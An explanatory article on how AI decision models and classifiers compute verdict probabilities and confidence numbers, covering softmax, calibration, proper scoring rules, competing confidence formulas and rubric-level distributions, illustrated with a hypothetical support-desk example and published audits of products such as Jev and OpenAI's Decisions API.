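# Classifier Probabilities, Confidence Numbers and the Explanation of AI Verdicts

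## Models that return a verdict and a number

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each message as spam or not spam. In September and October 2026, several companies began selling classifiers that accept questions in plain words, so a developer can ask almost anything about a text and get an answer and a number. Businesses use them to sort customer messages, approve or hold the actions of software agents, and grade the output of other AI systems. These models give no reasons, so it remains an open question what a person who has to rely on the answer can learn from the number, and whether the number can replace an explanation.

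In a hypothetical case, a customer complains that a shop charged her twice for one order, and an employee replies that the shop will refund the second charge to her card within ten days. The support desk's manager checks such replies by asking a model one question about each: "Does this reply resolve the request?" Here the model's verdict, meaning its answer to one question about one item, is yes. The model also returns 0.69, the probability it assigns to yes, written P(yes).

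### From scores to probabilities

In a typical modern classifier, a neural network turns the input into one raw score for each permitted answer. These scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and they have no unit. A function with the name softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive and keeps their order, and then divides each result by the total. With a as the logit for yes and b as the logit for no:

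P(yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose the network gives yes a logit of 1.3 and no a logit of 0.5. Raising e to each logit gives about 3.67 and 1.65, which add up to 5.32. The probability of yes is 3.67 divided by 5.32, or 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for no. With more possible answers, the calculation is the same except that the total has more terms.

The probabilities sum to one for any input because the softmax divides by the total. Even for a message in which nobody requested anything, the probabilities of yes and no would sum to one. The softmax also discards the absolute size of the logits. Logits of −5.2 and −6.0 produce the same 0.69 as 1.3 and 0.5, because the gap is 0.8 in both cases. P(yes) therefore compares the permitted answers only with one another and does not measure whether any of them suits the text.

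Developers deal with this by allowing one more answer. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a third-party guide to one of the new products, recommends adding an "other" option for this reason, and TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) reports the same advice from OpenAI. Adding an answer lowers the probabilities of the others. If "cannot assess" is added to the example with a logit of 0.5, P(yes) drops from 0.69 to 0.53, although the score for yes is unchanged.

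Engineers can also rescale the logits before the softmax. *Probability Calibration*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning framework Ludwig, gives the formula as softmax(logits / T), where T is the temperature. A temperature of 2 would turn the 0.69 into 0.60. The verdict would still be yes, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest.

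### Judges that write and models that do not

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also has a softmax. Its permitted answers are tokens, the words and pieces of words that could come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses an output, usually by writing a verdict and a reason. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, describe the two main uses of such judges. The judges score outputs against rubrics (lists of criteria) in benchmarks, and developers use their scores as rewards when training other models. The LLM judges in the paper's tests returned a verdict and an explanation, but no probability.

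A decision model returns probabilities over a fixed set of permitted answers and writes no free text. Jevals put one support ticket to a model of each kind. The customer's payouts had failed three times in a week, and he or she had two contractors to pay by Friday. On whether the customer needed a reply that day, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, an LLM, answered yes and added the Friday deadline and the repeated failures in brackets. Jev, a decision model from the start-up TypeSafe AI, returned yes with 0.89. A support manager can argue with Gemini's remark, for instance by pointing out that Friday is three days off. The 0.89 offers nothing to argue with. (Whether the remark in brackets had anything to do with how Gemini arrived at yes is a separate problem.)

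A decision model's output is easier for software to use because it contains no prose and its label always comes from a fixed list. A program that uses an LLM as a classifier has to ask for a label, find it in the returned text and check that it is a label the program knows. *The Decision Engine*, an AI Central newsletter article on the new products, reports that this fails when the LLM returns malformed data or an option that was never on the list.

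Older classifiers were also limited to a fixed set of categories, but they needed labelled examples of each one and had to be retrained to add another. With a decision model, the developer describes the options in words and can change them with each request. Machine-learning researchers call this zero-shot classification, and Jevals grants that critics who apply the term to Jev are nearly right.

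### How decision models spread

TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, after two years of work out of public view. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile on a conference site, TypeSafe's chief executive Diogo Almeida previously helped OpenAI develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught language models to follow instructions. TypeSafe markets Jev as a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output.

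Jev's speed advantage depends on the comparison. AI Central repeats TypeSafe's claim of a 40-fold to 200-fold speedup over frontier LLMs on comparable tasks. On Jevals' boards, a typical answer took 0.44 to 0.48 seconds from Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds from six LLMs, so Jev was at most about five times faster. The cheapest of the six cost slightly less per decision than Jev.

Competitors followed within days. According to AI Central, Fastino Labs released a small model on 24 September, Liquid AI released one on 29 September, and Cloudflare, Perplexity and Amazon's cloud division released theirs on 1 October. Perplexity's model, the Decider, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Rao and Callison-Burch, who tested version 1.1 two days after its release on 5 October, describe it as a further-trained copy of the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

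At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI previewed its Decisions API, which lets other companies' software send questions to a model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the public beta on 6 October and general availability on 22 October, when the limit rose from 200 to 400 questions per request. The API uses GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI advertises answers ten times as fast as those from its ordinary text interface. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nikunj Handa, who heads the company's API, said some tasks that had taken one to three seconds now take 100 to 180 milliseconds.

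Several of these products are language models that no longer generate text. Cloudflare and Perplexity both started from Qwen3.8-27B. Amazon took a smaller Qwen model and replaced the part that generates text with one that selects among options. GPT-6 Luna still generates text for customers who use its text interface. The term "decision model" therefore describes a form of output more than a kind of model, and the lack of a stated reason is at least partly a design choice. A developer could get a verdict from Luna through one interface and a reason through the other, but the reason would come from a separate run of the model.

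Some critics dispute that the category is new. Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, who created a similar model named Laya, complained after the launch that he had published the idea more than a year earlier. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, also says the architecture long predates Jev. Its engineer Ben O'Mahony sees no major innovation in it and attributes the attention to branding, Almeida's past at OpenAI and good demonstrations of what low latency makes possible. If the critics are right, older research on classifier probabilities also applies to the new products, which helps anyone trying to interpret their numbers.

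Jev has kept its early lead in use. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) reports that in the week to 21 October, two versions of Jev took the top two places among decision models by number of requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Some of its decisions matter a good deal to the people they affect. AI Engineer reports that Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model for closer review. It drops the other 4,000 at a stage that produces scores but no written reasons.

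### The three question types

Jev and the Decider offer the same three types of question, called Noul, Choice and Score. OpenAI's equivalents are predicate, choice and score.

A Noul (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes/no outcomes) returns a single number, P(yes). Jevals shows Jev an email about a parcel stuck at customs, with a link for paying a small release fee, and asks whether it is phishing; Jev returns 0.96. The developer's program has to turn that number into a verdict with a cut-off. Rao and Callison-Burch used 0.5, which makes the support reply, at 0.69, a yes. A manager who lets through only replies above 0.8 would send the same reply to a colleague for checking.

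Choice returns a probability for each of several named options (up to 255 in Jev's case), and the most probable option is the verdict. In another Jevals example, an AI coding agent proposes a command that would forcibly overwrite a shared copy of some code, and the options are to run it, ask a person first or block it. Jev's verdict was "ask", at 0.50, with "block" at 0.49. A log of only the verdict would not show how close the two were.

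Choice answers also carry a second number, the confidence, which the product computes as a summary of the answer probabilities. In TuttoTech's example for OpenAI, a customer writes that the shop charged an order twice, and the model picks the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. In Jev, AI Engineer explains, the confidence reflects how concentrated the probabilities are, and formulas differ between products.

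Score places the input on an ordered scale, such as the levels of a rubric, and returns the expected level: the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For the ticket about failed payouts Jevals had Jev rate the customer's frustration from 0 (calm) through 1 (mildly annoyed) and 2 (frustrated) to 3 (angry). Jev put 0.66 on "frustrated" and returned an expected level of 2.34, which is possible only if nearly all the remaining probability lay on "angry". No level has the number 2.34, so a developer who needs a verdict has to round. Rao and Callison-Burch also point out that their Score questions, which had no "cannot assess" option, left the model no way to abstain. (A later version of Jev added a fourth type, which draws a box around an object in an image; TypeSafe recommends it only for prototypes.)

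One request can hold many questions about the same text, and Jev evaluates each one independently. Jevals also asked Jev whether the coding agent's command could overwrite work that other people rely on, and Jev returned yes with 0.91. This answer was not the reason for "ask", because Jev computed the two separately. The same features of the command may have led to both answers, but the response doesn't show whether they did.

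### Three questions about 0.69

The manager who sees "yes, 0.69" beside the reply about the double charge may want to know how likely the reply is to resolve the request, how often the model is right, or why it returned yes in this case. The 0.69 can look like an answer to all three questions.

Models that return a verdict and a number come closest to estimating how likely yes is, but their estimates still have to be checked against outcomes. P(yes) is the model's own figure, and it matches actual outcomes only if about 69 in 100 replies that get 0.69 turn out to resolve the request. TypeSafe aims for this when it trains Jev, so answers with a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. This has to be tested on each new kind of text, and AI Engineer notes that developers can run Jev on their own data before they decide which answers a person should review.

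Measuring how often the model is right requires comparing its verdicts with labels, the reference answers that usually come from human raters. Suppose raters go through 500 support replies and the model's verdict matches theirs on 430. Its accuracy on that set is 86%. A second model might match the raters on only 300 of the 500 and still return the same 0.69 for the reply about the double charge, so a reader couldn't use that number to tell which model is more accurate.

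The model can return yes with a gap of 0.8 between the two logits for many reasons. The network may have responded to the promise of a refund within ten days, as the manager would hope. It may instead have responded to the polite tone, the length of the reply, or the word "refund", which would be just as common in a message refusing one. The softmax takes only the two logits as input, so the result is 0.69 in every case.

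## What the probability of a yes answer says

The support desk's manager could read "yes, 0.69" as a 69% chance that the reply about the double charge resolves the request. The model, however, has no view of what happens after the reply goes out. It computes the number from the text, the wording of the question and the list of permitted answers. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of Jev and Laya, lists these three as the inputs of any decision model. Written out in full, the number is

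P(yes) = P(the right answer is yes | text, question, permitted answers)

where the vertical bar means "given". Anything to the right of the bar can change the number. Just as the extra answer "cannot assess" lowered it, adding the order history to the text or replacing "resolve" with "address" may well move it.

For some yes/no questions, the right answer is an outcome that anyone can check later, such as whether a parcel arrives by Friday. Whether a reply "resolves" a request is a matter of judgement, so in practice the right answer is the raters' label. P(yes) then estimates how likely that label is to be yes, under whatever standard the raters applied. Outsiders can't look up that standard for Jev because, as Brom notes, TypeSafe has not published the model's training data.

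### Yes and no among all the other tokens

The softmax of an ordinary LLM covers every token in its vocabulary. Its raw output is therefore the probability that the next token is "yes", which is a claim about how a text continues. To get a P(yes) from it, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probability on all tokens that express yes, do the same for no, and divide:

P(yes) = mass on yes tokens / (mass on yes tokens + mass on no tokens)

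"Mass" means the total probability of a group of tokens. The formula needs groups because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens.

Suppose an LLM judge reads the reply about the double charge and puts 0.30 on yes tokens, 0.10 on no tokens and 0.60 on everything else. P(yes) is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. A second judge puts 0.72 on yes, 0.24 on no and 0.04 on everything else, and its P(yes) is also 0.75. The second judge was nearly certain to answer with one of the two words. The first was more likely to start with something else, perhaps "The", which could open a sentence in favour of either verdict, or "Partly", which is neither yes nor no. A developer who stores only the 0.75 can't recover this difference. Li, He and Li (2026), who read probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B this way in *Beyond Calibration*, therefore also logged the combined probability of yes and no, which would be 0.40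 for the first judge and 0.96 for the second.

The result also depends on how many tokens the developer can see. Li and his co-authors searched the 100 most likely tokens for forms of "yes" and "no". Gulati and Wunder used a commercial interface that shows only the top 20. If every form of "no" falls outside the visible list, the formula treats its probability as zero and returns exactly 1, whatever that probability really was.

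The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If an LLM gives "not" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "resolved" 0.8 as the next token, the answer "not resolved" has a probability of 0.40. Brom points out that these products add up to at most one over all the permitted answers, and that the remainder is again the probability of other text. According to the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to get decision-model output from unmodified language models, probabilities read from label tokens are also biased by the form of the label and the order of the options.

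*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the whole approach conflates confidence about the next token with uncertainty about the decision. An LLM can strongly favour one verdict and still spread its probability over several ways to begin the sentence. Dividing by the combined probability of yes and no removes some of that spread, but the formula still treats a "Yes" that opens a verdict the same as a "Yes" that opens "Yes, but only in part". A decision model avoids this particular problem. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a comparison on seven political science replications, describes Jev's probabilities as "defined over the answer options rather than over possible tokens". They assign no probability to other text, so they also can't show that the model might have answered in some other way.

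### What training pushes the number towards

A network starts with arbitrary probabilities, and training moves them in whatever direction lowers a penalty. Suppose 100 support replies look so alike to the network that it returns the same number p for all of them, and raters labelled 69 of them yes. The penalty for each reply is the squared gap between p and the label, with yes as 1 and no as 0. On average it comes to

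0.69 × (1 − p)² + 0.31 × p² = (p − 0.69)² + 0.2139

The right-hand side is smallest when p is 0.69, the share of yes labels. The average squared gap would be 0.31 if the model returned 1 for every reply, 0.25 if it returned 0.5, and about 0.21 if it returned 0.69. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true frequency gets the best expected score. The squared gap, which is the yes/no form of the Brier score, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

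The plain gap, a plausible alternative to its square, fails the test. The average penalty would be 0.69 − 0.38p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. A network trained on it would learn to return 1 for all 100 replies, and so would appear certain about every reply while being wrong about 31 of them.

According to Brom, Laya's code combines the logarithmic score with two other strictly proper rules. TypeSafe trains Jev for calibration (a match between probabilities and actual frequencies) in a stage it calls RLCD, but it has not published the reward. Even a known reward would not establish that Jev is calibrated, since Brom stresses that a proper objective guarantees nothing about the trained model. The network may be too small or too briefly trained to reach the best score, and the frequencies it learned come from its training texts. *JEV versus LLMs* likewise notes that any calibration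 RLCD achieves is on TypeSafe's data. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev's probabilities slightly under-confident on single yes/no questions, but too high when each of many labels got its own yes/no question.

An LLM's first stage of training also uses a logarithmic score, but this score rewards the model for predicting the next token in its training texts. Brom observes that neither this stage nor the later tuning on human preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often the answer is right. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the probabilities were reasonably calibrated after the first stage, but that tuning a model to follow instructions could make it overconfident.

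### Ambiguity and ignorance

Even when the probability is well calibrated, a group of cases that the model treats alike can have 69% yes labels for several reasons.

At one support desk, the replies promise a refund without giving a date, and raters disagree about whether a promise resolves anything. About 69 of every 100 raters would answer yes for any single reply. At another desk, all raters agree about every reply, but the answer depends on whether the bank accepts refunds to an expired card. The model has no information about the bank's rule, so it can't separate the 69 good replies in every 100 from the 31 useless ones. At a third desk, the raters accept any refund that arrives within ten days, and every reply promises one "in about ten days". These cases are so close to the ten-day limit that small details decide the answer, which is yes for 69 of every 100.

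The model returns 0.69 on all three desks and is perfectly calibrated on each, but what the manager should do depends on the source of the doubt. If the model lacks a fact, a colleague can settle the case by looking up the bank's rule. A colleague only adds one more vote when raters disagree about what "resolve" means, so the manager would do better to write a clearer standard. Statisticians call doubt epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain, and P(yes) combines the two.

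Whether P(yes) reflects disagreement among raters depends on how the developer turned their answers into labels. Suppose 69% of all possible raters would say yes to a certain reply. If the developer asks one randomly chosen rater about each such reply, 69% of the labels will be yes, and training with a proper scoring rule pushes P(yes) towards 0.69. If three raters vote on each reply and the majority decides, the share of yes labels rises to 77%. If several hundred raters vote, nearly every label is yes, and training pushes P(yes) close to 1 even though almost a third of raters would say no.

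Rao and Callison-Burch found signs of this gap between confidence and agreement. They collected Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of six sets of rubric questions that several people had rated. The raters had disagreed on 62 of these 72 errors, so high confidence didn't mean that people found the case clear. One reading they offer is that Jev's confidence measures how clearly the criterion's text, applied to the item, points to one answer. The raters may have followed conventions that the text left out.

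Brom also reviews a study by Shankaranarayana and colleagues (2026), who found that good calibration on familiar tasks doesn't show where a model lacks knowledge. A model might return 0.95 for a reply in a trade it has no knowledge of because the reply resembles good replies from other trades.

### Three formulas for confidence

Products and papers often report a confidence number instead of, or alongside, P(yes). At least three formulas are in use for yes/no questions, and they give very different numbers for the same answer.

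The simplest takes the probability of the verdict, max(p, 1 − p), where p is P(yes). For 0.69 it gives 0.69.

*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) quotes Jev's confidence formula from the documentation. The formula subtracts 1/K from the highest probability, where K is the number of options, and divides the result by 1 − 1/K, so an even split gets 0 and certainty gets 1. With two options it reduces to 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of yes, so a probability of 0.69 gives a confidence of 0.38. Jev returns no separate confidence for yes/no questions, so Rao and Callison-Burch used this formula to compute it themselves.

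Laya reports the probability of the verdict as "answer_confidence". Its "confidence" field instead uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. For two options, entropy in bits is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 for certainty. Laya's confidence is 1 − H, or 0.11 for our example.

| P(yes) | Verdict | max(p, 1 − p) | 2\|p − 0.5\| | 1 − H |
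|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | no | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | tie | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.69 | yes | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

A confidence of 0.38 is the difference between a 0.69 probability of yes and a 0.31 probability of no. It isn't itself a probability, though a manager might misread it as one and conclude that the verdict is probably wrong. The confidence also doesn't show whether the verdict is yes or no, since yes probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69 both give 0.38.

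The choice of formula matters most when a developer copies a cut-off from one product to another. A rule that accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.5 accepts everything under the simplest formula. Under Jev's formula, the same rule requires the verdict to have a probability of at least 0.75, and under Laya's entropy formula, at least about 0.89. Software that collects results from several providers can easily end up mixing confidence numbers from different formulas. Arize's evaluation tool Phoenix, for example, records a decision model's confidence when the provider reports one.

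For yes/no questions, Brom shows that all three formulas rank answers in the same order, so a developer can convert any cut-off exactly from one formula to another. With three or more options, this holds only between the highest probability and Jev's rescaled version of it, and only while the number of options stays the same. The entropy formula can reverse the order. For example, it gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 a lower confidence (0.05) than 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 (0.24), even though the first set has the higher maximum.

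### Stated confidence and repeated samples

Someone who uses an LLM judge can get a number in two other ways. One is to ask for it. The judge writes "yes, 85% sure", or returns a probability for yes and for no in a data format, as Li and his co-authors had Qwen do. This stated confidence is text. The model produces the digits in the same way as any other tokens, and nothing forces them to agree with the probability it gave to "yes" a moment earlier. A judge could put 0.60 on yes and then write that it is 95% sure. (Which of the two numbers is closer to the truth is an empirical matter and varies with the model.)

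He and colleagues argue that LLMs are more consistent when they use words such as "likely" than when they give exact figures, because their training texts are full of such phrases and contain few precise probabilities. Their system has the LLM choose among seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", then estimates from its answers what number each phrase stands for. A check of whether the phrases kept a consistent order found 87.6% agreement over 7,680 pairs of cases. This makes the phrases usable as a scale, but the final numbers come from a fitted statistical model, not directly from the LLM.

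The other way is to run the judge many times and count. If it returns yes in 69 of 100 runs, the share of yes answers is 0.69. This share estimates the same thing as the token-mass formula, provided the judge answers without writing anything first and draws each token at random according to its probability. Developers often set the temperature to 0 instead, which makes the judge pick the most probable token each time. A judge with 0.69 on yes and 0.31 on no would then return yes in practically all 100 runs, so the share would be close to 1 and would show only that the procedure is stable.

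A decision model's number may vary a little between repeated runs, but a reply at 0.69 remains a yes as long as the number stays above the cut-off. Rao and Callison-Burch sent one set of chemistry answers to Jev five times, and about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once. In a smaller check on other material, two runs of the LLM judge GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI doesn't allow to run at temperature 0, agreed on 71 of 82 verdicts. Neither figure measures how many of the verdicts were right, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

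When the judge writes a reason before its verdict, that reason becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. The number is then P(yes) given the question, the reply and this particular reason. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the verdict depends on the reason. They had an LLM write one assessment for each permitted answer, each time on the premise that this answer was correct. They then showed the model each assessment in turn and recorded the probability of every answer. For the support reply, one paragraph would argue that it resolves the request and another that it doesn't. If yes gets a high probability after both, the verdict is robust. If yes gets 0.95 after the favourable paragraph and 0.10 after the unfavourable one, the probability merely reflects which argument the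 model was given, and they label the case uncertain. On their five datasets, with three open models of that time, verdicts with low uncertainty matched human ratings more often than the rest.

When a model writes a reason before its verdict, a P(yes) of 0.95 may reflect little more than agreement with that reason. Repeated sampling can expose this in a way that the final token probabilities from a single run can't, because different runs may produce different reasons and reach different verdicts.

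### An ambiguous question, a missing option and a reworded question

"Does this reply resolve the request?" can mean "Does it promise what the customer asked for?" or "Can we close the case?" Suppose a model would return 0.95 for the first question and 0.30 for the second, since the money won't arrive for ten days. If 60% of raters read the question the first way and 40% the second, and each group answers yes at these rates, the share of yes labels is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. That number is right as a forecast of what a random rater will say, but badly off as an answer to either question. Asking both questions separately costs a fraction of a cent and removes the problem, but the manager first has to notice the ambiguity, which can't be seen from the 0.69.

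A missing option distorts the number differently. A customer complains about a rude employee, and the developer has asked whether billing, delivery or technical support should handle the message. A decision model has to divide a probability of 1 among the three, and if the message contains the word "invoice", billing might get 0.80. That probability is conditional on one of the three being right, but none is. Three separate yes/no questions can reveal that no option fits, because their probabilities don't have to sum to 1 and may all be low. Li and his co-authors report that TypeSafe's documentation also distinguishes choice questions, which are relative to their options, from yes/no questions, which are absolute.

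The check is only rough. Li and his co-authors asked Jev yes/no questions about three labels of which exactly one applied, and the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A sum of 0.2 would still be a clear warning, but 0.9 would mean little. Yes/no questions can also lack a suitable answer, for example when a message contains no request, and Jev's yes/no type has no "cannot assess" option. Rao and Callison-Burch could offer that option only by putting their yes/no criteria to Jev as choice questions.

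Rewording is the test with available measurements. If P(yes) were the probability of a fact, its values for "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" would have to sum to one. Li and colleagues put 480 such pairs of questions to Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, one pair for each of the three possible labels on 160 items. Of these items, 100 ask whether one sentence follows from another and 60 ask what a medical abstract implies for a research question.

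The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, and Qwen's by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from its first token and by 0.122 when Qwen stated them in its reply. Qwen's first-token probabilities erred toward "no". In 196 of the 480 pairs, a program with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both "the label is X" and "the label is not X". The word "not" wasn't the main cause, since Qwen also gave too low a probability when asked whether the label was one of the other two.

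Jev erred slightly towards yes. Its average gap was about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce, and the gaps were largest for uncertain answers, such as 0.69. Li and colleagues cite smaller audits with average gaps of 0.016 on sorting texts by topic and 0.045 on 48 judging examples. In another, the sums of pairs ranged from 0.71 to 1.42. So if Jev returns 0.69 for "Does this reply resolve the request?", it might return 0.37 for "Does this reply fail to resolve the request?", which implies 0.63 for the original question. With the manager's cut-off at 0.65, the reply would go out if Jev were asked the first question but wait for a colleague if it were asked the second.

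The manager can run this test on the desk's own questions without labels, because it compares the model only with itself. A large gap shows that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but both can be wrong even when the gap is small. For example, a model that returns 0.69 and 0.31 for a reply that every rater would reject passes the test perfectly.

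## What a spread across rubric levels says

Suppose the support desk's manager replaces the yes/no question with one that asks how well the reply resolves the request, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). The model now divides its probability among five ordered levels, and these five probabilities form the level distribution. One number fully describes the answer to a yes/no question, because P(yes) determines P(no). Five levels need four numbers, so a product that reports only a single score or confidence leaves out part of the distribution.

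### Four ways to summarise a distribution

The simplest summary is the most probable level. Another is the expected level, the weighted average that Score questions return. With p₀ to p₄ as the probabilities of levels 0 to 4, it is

E = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄

Variance and entropy describe the spread. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected level:

V = p₀(0 − E)² + p₁(1 − E)² + … + p₄(4 − E)²

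Entropy, the basis of Laya's confidence number, has one term for each level:

H = −(p₀ ln p₀ + p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₄ ln p₄)

Levels with zero probability add nothing to the entropy. The formula uses the natural logarithm, so an even split between two levels has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which equals 1 bit.

Three replies to customers could all have an expected level of 2 and still have very different distributions:

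| Distribution | Most probable level | Expected level | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain: 1 on level 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Split: 0.5 on level 0, 0.5 on level 4 | 0 and 4 tie | 2 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Clustered: 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on levels 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.04 |

A manager who sorts replies by expected level would find these three side by side. But for the reply with the split distribution, the model puts all the probability on useless and perfect.

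Whether the split or the clustered distribution is more uncertain depends on the measure. Variance is eight times as high for the split one because it depends on how far apart the levels are. Entropy doesn't depend on distance, and it is higher for the clustered one because the probability is spread over three levels instead of two. An even split between levels 2 and 3 would also have an entropy of 0.69, although those levels are only one step apart.

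Variance suits a score that goes into an average or a ranking, where an error of two levels is worse than an error of one. Entropy is better when each level triggers a different action and any wrong level is equally bad. Variance also assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, which few rubrics establish. The step from "not at all" to "slightly" may matter far more to a customer than the step from "mostly" to "completely".

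The best single level to report also depends on the penalty for errors. If the penalty is the squared distance to the true level, the average penalty for reporting x is V + (E − x)², which is lowest when x is the expected level, E. If only an exact match counts, the most probable level is best. For the split distribution, reporting 2 has an average squared error of 4 and never matches exactly. Reporting 0 doubles the average squared error to 8 but is exactly right half the time.

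### Scores that fall between levels

Researchers used expected levels before decision models existed. Liu and colleagues' G-Eval (2023), a method for grading generated text with an LLM, weights each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. According to the newsletter The Creativity Byte, Ocsai, a program that scores open-ended responses, used to keep only one score token and discard the probabilities of all the others. It now uses those probabilities to calculate a similar weighted score and a separate measure, from 0 to 1, of how far to trust that score.

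Jev's Score questions accept 2 to 10 levels. In an example from Jevals, a restaurant reviewer calls the food fine and the service slow but says the view made up for it. Jev assigned a probability of 0.69 to "mixed" (level 1) and 0.31 to "positive" (level 2), for an expected level of 1.31. The fraction helps with sorting because it places this review above one that is plainly mixed. But probabilities of 0.563 on "negative" (level 0) and 0.437 on "glowing" (level 3) would also give 1.31, so a developer who stores only the score can't tell whether the review was mixed with a slight lean toward positive or the probability was split between the two extremes.

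The expected level also doesn't measure certainty, although a number on a scale from 0 to 1 is easy to misread that way. AWS's *Score definitions*, a documentation page for Amazon's content filters, warns that the severity score describes how strongly a text matches a harmful category, not how sure the model is. So a severity of 0.4 may be a confident finding of mild content.

According to TypeSafe's documentation, as quoted by Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev evaluates each level separately, without access to the level's number or its neighbours, rather than estimating a position along a line. A description such as "better than the level below" would therefore give it no usable information. The documentation also describes the levels as weak in numerical calibration, which is a reason not to read 0.69 on "mixed" as a tested 69% chance.

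The same levels can get different probabilities when a developer presents them as the options of a Choice question instead of the levels of a Score question. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two on FED-Turn, a set of chatbot replies that crowd workers had rated "no", "somewhat" or "yes" on several criteria. "Somewhat" made up 32.6% of the labels, 29.1% of the Score answers and 11.2% of the Choice answers. Score matched the label exactly in 66.7% of cases and Choice in 56.2%.

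Most of the gap between Choice and Score comes from the probabilities themselves, and little of it from the rule that turns them into a verdict. The two rules can give different verdicts. With 0.4 on "no", 0.1 on "somewhat" and 0.5 on "yes", the most probable level is "yes", but the expected level is 1.1, which rounds to "somewhat". When the researchers swapped the rules, Choice's probabilities gave 55.4% with the rounded expected level, and Score's gave 64.6% with the most probable level. A spread that Jev returns for a Score question might look quite different if the developer had asked a Choice question about the same text.

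### Returned confidence on choice and score questions

Jev returns a confidence number with both question types. An interactive demo from TypeSafe approximates this number for three options, but Rao and Callison-Burch found no exact formula for it in the documentation. They compared the returned numbers with the formula given earlier, which rescales the highest probability by the number of options, K.

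For Choice, the match is very close. Over 3,414 answers, the average difference was 0.006 and the largest was 0.0225, slightly more than rounding to two decimals would produce. The Decider's Choice confidence follows the formula exactly, apart from tiny floating-point errors.

The formula uses only the highest probability, so it gives the split and the clustered distribution the same confidence, 0.375. A rule that sends every answer with confidence below 0.5 to a colleague would send both, although the split distribution leaves open whether the reply is useless or perfect. An entropy-based confidence such as Laya's would be higher for the split distribution (0.57) than for the clustered one (0.35), but a manager worried about large errors needs the reverse.

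K is the total number of options, including "not applicable". If the manager adds that option and the model gives it no probability, the confidence for a highest probability of 0.5 rises from 0.375 to 0.40. The difference is larger on shorter scales. With two options, a highest probability of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.20, and adding an unused third option raises it to 0.40.

The formula doesn't work for Score questions. Its results differed from Jev's returned confidence by a median of 0.10 and by as much as 0.46, and they don't match the Decider's Score confidence either. Rao and Callison-Burch found no replacement and used the numbers as the products returned them. A developer therefore can't reuse a cut-off from Choice questions for Score questions, even within the same product. It is safer to compute the variance or entropy from the probabilities, which Jev returns for both types.

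### Where a wide spread comes from

The item itself may be borderline. If a reply promises the refund but gets the date slightly wrong, a model may reasonably divide its probability between levels 2 and 3. In this case the spread reflects an ambiguity in the reply, and a colleague who reads the reply can decide which level fits.

The level descriptions may also overlap. For learners' essays, Rao and Callison-Burch used a grammar scale whose level 4 reads "Minimal errors in grammar and usage", while level 5 allows "few or no errors". An essay with two small mistakes fits both. A model that splits its probability between them is applying the scale correctly, and a second opinion on the essay won't help. The manager can check for this by comparing many replies. If the model splits its probability between levels 3 and 4 on almost every good reply, the descriptions probably overlap.

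A criterion that combines two qualities can push the probability towards both ends of the scale. One of the researchers' criteria for assistant replies covers both whether the reply includes all pertinent facts and whether it is free of factual errors. A short answer that is entirely true but leaves out half the facts does well on accuracy and badly on completeness. Separate questions about the two would show whether the model was unsure about either.

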